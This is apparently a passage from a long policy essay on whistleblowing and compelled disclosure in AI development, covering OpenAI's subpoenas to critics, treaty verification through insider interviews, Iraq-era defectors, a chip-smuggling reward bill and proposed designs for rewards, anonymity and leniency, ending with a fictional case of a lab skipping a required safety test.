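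OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers 17 days after the subpoena's deadline. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the subpoena. But colleagues who, like Tomek Korbak, had raised worries about monitoring could not know whether the letter's demand would cover them. Alabama could have reduced the risk by first asking for the warnings with names replaced by codes, and then asking for the identities of the few witnesses it needed.

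### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Private companies involved in a lawsuit can use compulsion too. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena on Nathan Calvin at his home. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time staff that had worked on SB 53 while California was debating it. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

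OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests. Zvi reproduces them in *OpenAI #15*, a highly critical account. Most mention Musk or his companies, but one is for all of Encode's funding sources, and another is for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. Calvin said the subpoena covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

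Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial rival, because Encode had backed Musk without fully disclosing its funding. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said "all" is standard language that lawyers then negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. OpenAI does have good reason to ask who is helping Musk, since he is suing the company, but that explains the requests about Musk much better than the demand for everything about a state bill.

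OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, who says neither had been involved in the Musk case. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had talked to about its restructuring. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the groups it subpoenaed, accepts that the company was entitled to make narrow requests about Musk. But he calls the actual demands either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and says the legal fees alone are in effect a tax on criticism.

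Encode refused to hand over any documents and says it heard nothing more, so OpenAI probably learned very little from the subpoena. But current or former OpenAI employees could have discussed SB 53's whistleblower protections with Encode in private, and if Encode had complied, OpenAI could have found out who they were.

Nobody has shown that the subpoenas made an insider stop talking to advocacy groups. But when Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas, he began by saying that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

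### Keeping records and limiting their use

The law is toughest on destroying records. Alabama ordered OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, including privileged ones, and to report any loss immediately. The 15 attorneys general also warned that failing to keep records could lead to court sanctions. Under federal law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started. In a federal lawsuit, a judge can tell the jury to assume that deleted messages were damaging, but only after finding that the party responsible for the loss intended to keep them from the other side. That intent is hard to prove when an app has deleted messages automatically for years.

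These penalties can't recover a note that nobody wrote. AI companies may find it harder than GM did to avoid creating records, because computers log what a model does without anyone choosing the words. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions from such logs. Logs reveal much less about who understood the danger and what they told their managers, and a company can switch off the monitoring or never install it.

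Companies can't make ordinary research privileged just by copying in a lawyer, and the privilege doesn't protect advice used to commit a crime or fraud. A judge can reject a false claim of privilege, but the other side first has to know that the document exists and challenge the claim.

Limiting how regulators can use disclosed information reduces the incentive to avoid knowledge. If a regulator promised not to base a fine on a test result that a company had disclosed, the cost of disclosure might fall from $15 million to $5 million, and the company in the earlier example would run the test. But too broad a promise would let a guilty company escape punishment by disclosing everything just before investigators arrived. It would also reduce the sanctions that fund whistleblower rewards. The FAA avoids much of this problem because it agrees not to use the report itself but can still use its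 other evidence, and it does not waive penalties for deliberate violations. Under the same approach, an AI company could safely disclose a failed test but could still face a fine for knowingly releasing the model afterwards.

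## Do rewards and interviews work against secret or foreign projects?

A regulator can offer leniency only to a company it could otherwise punish. When the hazardous work belongs to a state, or to a company that a foreign government protects, outsiders usually can't subpoena the records, inspect the site or collect a fine to pay for a reward.

The insider may also face prison. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant near Dimona, gave The Sunday Times photographs he had taken inside. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. In the earlier formula, L includes years of freedom, and p is low because whoever pays may be unable to check the report. The reward would therefore have to be very large, and some people wouldn't risk prison for any sum.

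The problem is milder for secret projects at home. An employee on a classified US programme can take a concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but would probably commit a crime by giving classified details to a private prize fund or a foreign inspector.

### What the proposals would ask of insiders

Several plans for checking that countries keep to an international AI agreement still rely partly on insiders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect banned training runs or undeclared data centres. For whistleblowers, it suggests money for verified information, anonymous reporting channels, legal support and protection that works across borders.

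Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing as a "national technical means", a method that one country can use without another's permission. In arms control, the term normally refers to satellites, radar and other state-owned technology, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Whistleblowing fits the term badly, because a state can stop an engineer from making a phone call even if it can't stop a satellite. Wasil's team recognises this and suggests regular face-to-face interviews, which do need the state's permission.

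*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three use security features in AI chips or devices attached to them, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Encryption doesn't protect an engineer whose screen is being filmed, so the inspected country would have to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby building controlled by the inspectors. All visits would be the same length, so that a long conversation wouldn't expose a whistleblower. Employees could check what their employer had declared about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. Whistleblowers might receive asylum or money, though the inspectors could limit payment to claims they could confirm independently.

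*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, along with some AI research. Article X provides for whistleblower protection, incentives and assistance, and the notes to the draft mention asylum and money. Article IX suggests that the United States and China interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them. It would also let the two countries track those researchers' jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researcher's home state could oversee the interviews "to ensure no misconduct", whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International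 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends neutral interviews with guarantees of safety.

All these plans work best when many people know the secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. If a state gave the work to only 20 people, that chance would fall to 18%, and if vetting also reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, it would fall to 2%. Baker and colleagues say that for this reason it is unclear how reliable these methods are, and add that AI systems may replace many of the engineers who could have talked.

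Asylum also creates a conflict of interest, because a country that sheltered a rival's AI researchers would gain their skills. The United States gained the skills of German rocket engineers by employing them after the Second World War under Project Overcast, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. A rival would therefore have reason to treat an offer of asylum as recruitment and stop its researchers from travelling.

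For people who do leave their country, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants. Four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied received death threats, so refuge may matter more than money to some. But current law limits S visas to 250 informants a year in criminal and terrorism cases. An engineer who reported AI training abroad that broke no US law probably wouldn't qualify.

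### Interviewing Iraq's scientists

UN inspectors tried compulsory interviews in a hostile state before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 required Iraq to give them private access to anyone they wanted to question. The inspectors could hold interviews inside or outside Iraq and help interviewees and their families leave the country. The US Senate passed a bill that would have offered residence to Iraqi weapons scientists who cooperated, but it never became law.

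Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that his team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at a government office. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. By 7 March his team had asked 38 people and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week, with an American invasion force already in the region. Blix had been wary of interviews abroad from the start, saying his team would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. He eventually said he would soon request them, but his inspectors left on 18 March without holding any.

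After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no significant stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The scientists who had denied that Iraq had such weapons were therefore mostly right, but inspectors couldn't give their denials much weight because scientists who were lying out of fear would have said the same thing.

Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that a secret programme exists. If it does, a scientist will deny it 95% of the time in front of a government minder, but only 50% of the time when speaking safely abroad. If there is no programme, everyone denies it. Ten denials in front of minders would lower the officials' estimate only to 58%, while ten abroad would lower it to about 0.2%, assuming the scientists hadn't agreed on a story. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country that is keeping its promises should want its scientists to speak in private.

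The Iraqi experience counts against letting a researcher's home state oversee interviews, which the draft treaty allows. An official in the room could stop foreign inspectors from stealing secrets but would also frighten the witness. Baker and colleagues offer a better compromise, in which the two sides agree on the permitted questions beforehand and employees can tell their government afterwards if an inspector pressed them to answer others.

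### Curveball and Pasechnik

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer with the codename Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on biological weapons laboratories hidden in trucks. The Germans shared his account with the United States but wouldn't let American intelligence officers question him. By September 2001, US military intelligence had circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the story to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. In 2005, a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the American belief in mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on al-Janabi.

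The story had already failed several checks. Satellite images showed a wall across the route Janabi said the trucks used, but analysts assumed Iraq had built it to deceive them. A German official had told a CIA officer that Janabi might be a fabricator. Another defector seemed to support the story, but military intelligence had already warned that he was unreliable. Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the site and found no evidence for Janabi's account. The CIA first questioned him directly in March 2004 and soon concluded he had made it up.

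Janabi stood to gain a new home and an income. German media later reported that the intelligence service had paid him about €3,000 a month until 2008. In a 2011 interview with The Guardian, he admitted inventing the trucks, said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, and denied that he had lied to get asylum. He isn't a reliable witness to his own motives, and he could easily have wanted both asylum and Saddam's fall. He also suffered little for lying, since he kept his home in Germany after the truth came out.

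Vladimir Pasechnik also wanted refuge, but his story was true. He ran a Leningrad institute belonging to Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed biological weapons. In 1989 he defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He revealed that the Soviet programme was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought, and that it was working on antibiotic-resistant plague.

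British specialists questioned Pasechnik in person and could test his knowledge of the science. His claims were unwelcome because Western leaders were trying to support Mikhail Gorbachev and didn't want to damage arms-control talks. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Soviet sites, including his old institute, and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who had helped hide the programme from those visitors, defected in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year.

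Both men received asylum, so officials can't tell whether a defector is lying from his wish for refuge. Officials could question Pasechnik directly, check his claims on site and compare them with a second insider's account, whereas the Americans assessing Janabi's story had summaries from another country's spies. Many of these Americans also worked for a government that was preparing for war and had a use for the story, which made it easier to explain away the wall.

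Officials can also ignore the parts of a true account that don't suit them. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected to Jordan in 1995. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. After he left, Iraq handed over many documents about its past programmes. Kamel returned to Iraq in 1996, and Saddam's supporters killed him within days. In 2002 American officials cited his defection to show how much Iraq had hidden, but did not mention his claim that Iraq had destroyed the weapons.

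People listening to a defector from an AI project could have similar biases. A government or company that wanted fewer limits on its own work would welcome a report that a rival was cheating. Inspectors could check a claim about a hidden data centre against satellite images, electricity use and chip purchases, but they would find it much harder to check a claim that a few researchers had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

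Paying only for confirmed claims protects against made-up claims, but a state that blocks inspections can prevent confirmation and so make the reward nearly worthless. Asylum, by contrast, will go to some liars, because people in danger need it before anyone can check their stories. A country could reduce the temptation to lie by basing asylum on the danger people face at home, so that inventing a more alarming secret wouldn't help them.

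### Paying for evidence of smuggled chips

The closest thing to a reward scheme for foreign AI projects is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill on chip smuggling that would pay people who expose violations of American export controls. Republican Senator Mike Rounds and Democratic Senator Mark Warner sponsored the bill, which had passed the Senate by late May 2026.

According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected, on terms similar to the SEC's. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Employers could not retaliate. The fines would also go into a fund that supports the programme.

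These rewards could be large. Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million shipment could bring a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. Even with a 10% chance of success, the expected reward would be $2 million to $6 million, more than the $1.2 million expected loss used earlier. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

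Collecting the money is harder. A smuggler's shell company in Southeast Asia may have nothing left to pay, but large American suppliers do pay. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to a $300 million penalty for sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and a whistleblower's share of a similar penalty would be $30 million to $90 million.

The bill excludes people linked to sanctions lists. If officials interpreted this broadly, it could rule out employees of blacklisted Chinese buyers, who may know best where the chips went. The reported terms don't include a visa or asylum. The money might persuade a warehouse manager in Malaysia, but probably not an engineer in China who expected to go to prison.

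In early December 2026 the bill still seemed to be waiting for a House vote. Congress was adding other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version contained the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final package. Neither report mentions the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Unless the final defence bill includes it or the House passes it separately, it will lapse in January.

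The required investigation could matter as much as the payment. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer that came up in Jensen Huang's testimony, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Lau and colleagues report that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. But an insider who thought a powerful company could influence a case would expect less from reporting it, whatever percentage the reward offered.

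Investigators can prove that somebody diverted a chip by comparing its serial number, invoice and customs record with its current location. Prosecutors already bring such cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes charges in 2026 against three people for allegedly conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. The Chip Security Act would add a way to verify where chips are, which could help investigators check an insider's report without entering the country.

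The law can still be confusing, because a restricted chip in China may be there legally. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could also rent such chips in overseas data centres through a loophole. But investigators usually have to establish only whether a licence covers the shipment, not whether the chip itself is dangerous.

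A diverted chip also remains evidence for as long as it exists, while a training run ends. At half their maximum speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could exceed the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in about 12 days. An inspector who arrived a month later might find the same chips running a harmless chatbot, and the violator would control the logs of the earlier run. An insider could explain what had happened, but investigators would need records or a second witness to confirm it. If the treaty banned "dangerous" training instead of setting a numerical limit, investigators would also have to show that the model was dangerous, possibly without obtaining a copy.

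## How should rewards and compulsion be designed for AI?

A domestic regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector because it can demand a company's logs, fine the company for a breach and pay the whistleblower from the fine. Three groups have published advice for legislators who want to set up such a system for AI: Ganz and Koch, in their July 2026 guide for AIWI; Beri and Baker; and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

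### What insiders may report, and what earns money

The narrowest option is to protect only reports of lawbreaking, as California's general whistleblower statute does. Courts find this easy to apply, but it doesn't protect an employee who warns the government about a dangerous model whose release breaks no law. LawAI wants new statutes to protect such employees.

A wider law would cover any "substantial and specific danger" to the public, the phrase used in the pending federal bill. Illinois already uses this standard for all employees, and the federal government uses it for its own staff. The word "specific" should exclude vague unease, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. SB 53 covers danger only if it could arise in one of a few listed ways. Writing about an early draft of that bill, LawAI gave the example of a model that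 offers terrorists expert help with conventional explosives, which weren't on the list. Ganz and Koch would not limit the causes, which makes sense because nobody can list in advance every way a new model might hurt people.

The law also has to set the standard an employee's belief must meet. Ganz and Koch would protect a belief that a reasonable person with similar expertise would share. LawAI would require only good faith, as Illinois does. LawAI's rule would protect a researcher with a sincere but unusual theory about a model, while Ganz and Koch's might not. Good faith is probably the better rule for protection, since the first person to notice a new kind of hazard may be the only one who believes it is real.

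The rule for protecting whistleblowers would be a poor rule for paying them, but protection and payment don't need the same scope. If payment depends on a sanction, a court or regulator has tested the claim and the offender supplies the money, but the whistleblower may wait years and gets nothing for exposing a danger that breaks no law. A law could instead pay once officials verify a specific fact, such as a skipped test, an unreported incident or a result that executives misdescribed. It could also combine the two, with a modest payment on verification and a share of any later sanction. An insider who warned that a design was dangerous in principle would then be protected but not paid.

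### Minimum and maximum amounts

A minimum payment would help insiders who can't predict the fine. With the $1.2 million expected loss used earlier and an even chance of verification, the payment would have to exceed $2.4 million, so $3 million would be enough. Fines would have to rise too, because a $3 million reward for exposing a violation fined $1 million would invite the collusion described earlier. A minimum fine of $10 million would prevent this.

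A cap on rewards would also help, because a reward as large as the $180 million calculated earlier might lead managers to restrict who sees test results. With a cap of $30 million, an insider with a one-in-ten chance of success could still expect $3 million on average, which is more than a guaranteed loss of $2 million. Star researchers may have much more to lose, so the office should be able to exceed the cap for someone who proves a larger loss.

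Very large sanctions can also make accusations harder to interpret. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who can abuse several subordinates, each of whom can accuse him. When the punishment is large compared with what the boss gains, abusing one person gives him more reason to leave the others alone. A victim then has less reason to expect others to back up the accusation, which matters because people decide whether to report partly based on what they think others will do. When the punishment is extremely large relative to the gain, reports provide almost no information and abuse is common. Smaller punishments are one remedy, but an AI regulator can often avoid the problem by checking a report against logs instead of counting how many people make the same accusation.

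Beri and Baker also warn that introducing very high sanctions and rewards all at once might make companies resist audits. They suggest that it may sometimes be better to start with a few laws and gradually extend the programme to others.

### Who receives the report?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover someone who reveals the same secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law, so a law that protects warnings about danger should extend the immunity to these disclosures.

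Companies have legitimate reasons to worry about secrecy. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could steal a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and published details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. It suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports to a secure government office or hotline. Ganz and Koch would let insiders report to an attorney general, regulators, the police or members of Congress. A single office could develop expertise and security, but insiders would have no alternative if the government in power wanted to suppress their report. As a compromise, the law could let any of these officials receive a report but require them to send the technical files to the specialist office.

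For classified work, a small team with security clearance could investigate and tell the rest of the office only that a demand for records was justified.

Legislators must also decide whether whistleblowers have to report internally first. Requiring this would let companies fix honest mistakes quickly but would also warn guilty managers. The SEC leaves the choice to the whistleblower. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report, so they don't lose their place to a colleague. A shorter period would make sense for AI, where staff may already be using the dangerous model. Ganz and Koch would also make companies provide an anonymous internal channel, ideally run by the board and independent of executives and the legal team, with monthly updates for the person who reported. Keeping company lawyers out should make it harder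 for the company to claim that a complaint is privileged.

### Hiding the reporter with noise

All three groups want confidential reporting, and Beri and Baker suggest anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. But if only one engineer knew about a skipped test, the arrival of inspectors identifies that engineer as the source. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show that if an authority responds too predictably to reports, it helps the wrongdoer aim threats at the person reporting and may receive no reports.

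Suppose there are 100 AI projects, each with one engineer who would know if a certain test was skipped. Ten projects skipped it, and all ten engineers report this. Each manager has threatened to fire the engineer if inspectors come.

| Inspections after a report | Inspections without a report | Total inspections | Share of inspected projects with a reporter | Added risk of dismissal from reporting |
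|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 100% | 100 points |
| 100% | 20% | 28 | 36% | 80 points |
| 80% | 20% | 26 | 31% | 60 points |
| 100% | 40% | 46 | 22% | 60 points |

In the first row, a manager's threat costs nothing if it works, because the engineer stays silent, no inspectors come, and no one is fired. With random inspections, a manager who carries out the threat also has to fire engineers who stayed silent. If replacing an engineer costs $1 million and inspectors visit a fifth of projects at random each year, the threat costs the company an average of $200,000 a year for each engineer threatened.

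The regulator can add noise by ignoring some reports, as in the third row, but it would miss two of the ten skipped tests. The approach in the fourth row protects engineers equally well without ignoring any reports, but it requires 20 more inspections. The extra inspections seem worthwhile when the hazard could be severe. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so inspectors would have to choose randomly among tests or teams as well as companies.

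Adding noise to answers increased reporting in a related setting. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about harassment by managers. For some workers, the system automatically recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded complaint no longer proved that the worker had complained. The sample was 2,245 workers, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. According to a later version of the paper, the noise increased reports of physical harassment by 290% (from 1.5% of workers), sexual harassment by 271% (from 1.8%) and threats by 45% (from 9.9%). Removing the names of workers' teams alone did not significantly increase reporting.

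Researchers can recover the true rate because they know how often the system changes an answer. If g is the share of "no" answers it changes and y is the share of answers recorded as "yes", the share of people who really said yes is

(y − g)/(1 − g)

An AI regulator could ask a company's 200 safety staff whether a manager had told them to skip or soften a test. If the system had a 20% chance of changing each "no" to "yes", and it recorded 48 complaints (24%), the formula would give a true rate of about 5%, or ten people. This is an estimate, because the number of changed answers varies by chance, and it would be unreliable for a team of five. The regulator could use the survey to choose which company to examine, but not as the basis for a reward, because many of the people recorded as complaining had answered "no".

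If the company identifies the reporter anyway, the reporter has to rely on retaliation law for protection. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Retaliation is hard for employees to prove in cases like this. Ganz and Koch propose a legal presumption that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation. They would also protect reports that people make as part of their job, which would help safety researchers whose job is to raise concerns.

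### Lies, mistakes and the people who screen them

A penalty for a false report should apply only after a separate proceeding has established that the person knew the claim was untrue. Ganz and Koch would protect reports whatever the motive, so a grudge would not be evidence of lying. None of the three sets of recommendations includes a specific penalty for lying. This omission matters more for Beri and Baker's proposal because they want to pay for tips.

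People who report anonymously can still face such a penalty. When somebody reports anonymously to the SEC, their lawyer checks their identity and keeps a statement they signed under penalty of perjury. The lawyer must hand over the statement if the SEC suspects that they knowingly lied. An online platform without lawyers would be easier to use but would lose this safeguard.

Honest mistakes call for good reviewers instead. Ganz and Koch say an agency needs its own technical experts or ready access to them. It should also acknowledge reports quickly, respond in substance by a deadline and publish figures on outcomes. They cite the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. Hiring 20 specialists at the median pay they report for an Anthropic engineer would cost about $11 million a year, less than 2% of the $600 million fine used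 earlier. Few governments pay such salaries, but the total is small compared with what is at stake. Two reviewers should judge each report separately, and neither should hold shares in the accused company or its competitors.

### Participants and the first to confess

Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. Denying rewards to everyone involved would therefore lose valuable witnesses. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce the reward of somebody who planned and started the fraud, and a person convicted for their part in it gets nothing. An AI law could likewise pay an engineer who followed instructions and soon reported them, but not the executive who gave them.

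Cartel law goes further by forgiving the offence. In a cartel, companies that should compete secretly agree on prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised lenient treatment to the first member to confess, even if an investigation has already begun. Suppose each member faces a $50 million penalty and a 10% chance that officials discover the cartel unaided. The expected cost of staying silent is $5 million. If a member also thinks there is a 40% chance that another will confess first, the risk of being caught rises to 46% and the expected cost to $23 million. Because only the first to confess is promised leniency, a cartel can break up just because its members suspect one another.

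Leniency's effect is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used 20 years of US indictments and similar filings to study how discoveries changed over time. His results are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) summarises the pattern as a rise in discoveries around the programme's introduction, then a return to earlier levels.

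Discoveries can return to earlier levels because leniency has deterred cartels. Suppose there are 100 cartels and officials find 10% a year, or ten. If leniency doubles the detection rate, they find 20. If companies then form fewer cartels, so that only 50 exist, officials find ten again. But a temporary burst of confessions followed by a return to the old detection rate would produce the same pattern.

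Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, collected 524 US cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and analysed 247 of them in detail. The stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on how quickly cartels broke up, although it was somewhat associated with fewer forming. Like Miller's data, theirs include only cartels that prosecutors chose to pursue. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimate that 80–90% of American leniency applications came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation, so confessions may more often strengthen an existing case than start a new one.

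Leniency would give members of most AI teams little reason to confess, because they face no personal penalty that an amnesty could remove. It could work where several people or companies are liable, for example when two executives sign a false safety certificate, a developer and an evaluator agree to alter a result, or a supplier and a broker smuggle chips. In a laboratory experiment by Spagnolo and colleagues, high fines deterred cartels under a leniency policy even when outsiders had no chance of detecting them. A token fine for signing a false certificate would therefore give the signers little reason to confess.

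FREE Policy Briefs recommends leniency for corruption too, with a single office where people can confess to several crimes at once. AI would need a similar office, because a false safety certificate may also deceive investors or government customers. An engineer with an amnesty from the AI regulator alone could still be prosecuted for the other offences. Employees should also be able to confess separately from their company, or executives could claim the amnesty for the company and leave junior staff to take the blame.

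### Using tips and subpoenas together

A tip makes a subpoena more precise and therefore easier to enforce. An investigator can ask for the log of a particular test instead of everything about safety. The investigator can then use the response to check the tip, because a test number the tipster invented should match nothing in the records of the company or its cloud provider.

Investigators can also use the tip to check the company's response. If an insider has described eight test logs and the company produces seven while swearing that its response is complete, investigators know to look for the missing log. They should ask for more than the insider described, partly to hide the source and partly to see whether the company is candid about things it doesn't realize they already know.

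Combining rewards with compelled testimony could also allow whistleblowers to be rewarded when the original danger was legal. A company that gives a regulator a false answer commits a separate offence, for which the EU's AI Act already provides large fines. If a law paid whistleblowers a share of such fines, an insider could earn money by exposing the false answer even though the underlying experiment broke no rule. If the company answered honestly, it would owe no fine, and the regulator would learn of the danger.

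The SEC doesn't reward people it has already questioned, which encourages people to come forward early. In an AI law, a subpoena to a company shouldn't disqualify all its staff. Employees could have 30 days to come forward for a smaller reward, which would give them a reason to correct a misleading response from the company.

Granting use immunity helps when a junior employee carried out an order and can't describe it without confessing to a crime. Before the interview, prosecutors should seal a record of the evidence they already hold, so that they can prove it didn't come from the testimony. The AI office should have to consult prosecutors first, because a hasty grant could ruin a case against the person most responsible.

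Companies may avoid safety testing if the results can be used against them in court, so the law can limit that use. People who sue over a plane crash in the United States can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, although they can prove the facts in other ways. An AI law could similarly keep a disclosed test result out of lawsuits while still admitting logs that show what executives did after they saw it.

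Shielding names is harder, because even if a regulator lets a company replace names with codes, somebody at the company has to read the complaints to assign the codes. A demand for all records of a test doesn't require the company to compile a list of critics, unlike Alabama's request for everyone who had raised a concern. Investigators can find the relevant names in the records and approach those people privately. They may not be able to keep the names secret permanently, since a criminal defendant is entitled to confront the witnesses at trial.

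### Where the published recommendations differ

| Choice | Ganz and Koch | LawAI | Beri and Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for tips | Not proposed | Not proposed | 10–30% of the sanction, or more |
| Dangers that break no law | Protected, whatever the cause | Protected if substantial and specific | Main concern is breaches of AI rules |
| Where reports go | Several authorities and Congress | A hotline or designated office | A dedicated whistleblower office |
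| Outside evaluators | Protected | Protected | Auditors perhaps ineligible for rewards |
| Confidentiality agreements | Can't block protected reports | Can't waive protection | Not addressed |
| Foreign staff | Temporary right to stay after dismissal | Not addressed | Visas for informants abroad |

Rewards are the biggest disagreement, mostly because some proposals leave them out. Ganz and Koch don't argue against paying for tips, and LawAI mentions that a few federal laws pay for them. Their proposals would reduce what an insider loses by reporting, while Beri and Baker's would also increase what an insider gains. Protection and rewards can work together, but protection alone is cheaper and probably easier to pass. LawAI calls whistleblower laws a "low-cost, innovation-friendly" way to gather information, a description that might not fit a law with nine-figure rewards as well.

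The recommendations on auditors are also compatible. An evaluator who finds a hazard should be able to tell the government without being sued. But it is already evaluators' paid job to look for hazards, and if they could also earn millions by reporting them, companies would have a strong reason to keep evaluators out. Protecting evaluators without rewarding them would avoid giving companies that reason.

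### A skipped test, from tip to payment

For example, a law could require developers to test the final version of each new model for hacking ability before staff use it, and to certify that they have done so. Skipping the test would bring a fine of at least $10 million. A government AI safety office would pay a whistleblower $3 million when it verified a breach, and later 10–30% of any fine it collected, minus the $3 million already paid.

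Mara is an engineer at Larkfield, a fictional AI laboratory. She notices that Larkfield has certified that it tested its finished model, but the logs she can see record only a test of an earlier, weaker version. She reports this through the board's internal channel, and the matter is closed two weeks later without explanation.

In week four, Mara's lawyer sends the office an anonymous report that gives the test's number, its date and the location of the logs. Mara signs a statement under penalty of perjury, which the lawyer keeps. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of verification and a 30% chance of a $60 million fine, of which she would receive 20%, her expected reward is $4.2 million, well above her expected loss of $1.2 million.

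Two reviewers separately find the report credible. In week seven the office demands logs of the last eight certified tests from Larkfield and from three other developers chosen at random. It doesn't ask who complained. Larkfield sends seven logs and a written summary of the eighth test, and a manager swears that the response is complete. The office then obtains billing records from Larkfield's cloud provider, which show that nobody ran the finished model on the test date.

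The manager refuses to answer questions because signing a false statement is a crime. Prosecutors seal their existing evidence and grant him use immunity, and he testifies that a vice-president told him to skip the test. The office orders Larkfield to run the test. The model fails, and Larkfield stops using it until engineers fix the problem. The failure can't increase the fine, but the records of the skipped test can be used in full.

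Larkfield guesses that Mara was the source and fires her in week 12. The law presumes retaliation because fewer than 90 days have passed since her report. She has to give up her anonymity to use that presumption. A judge orders Larkfield to reinstate her while the case continues.

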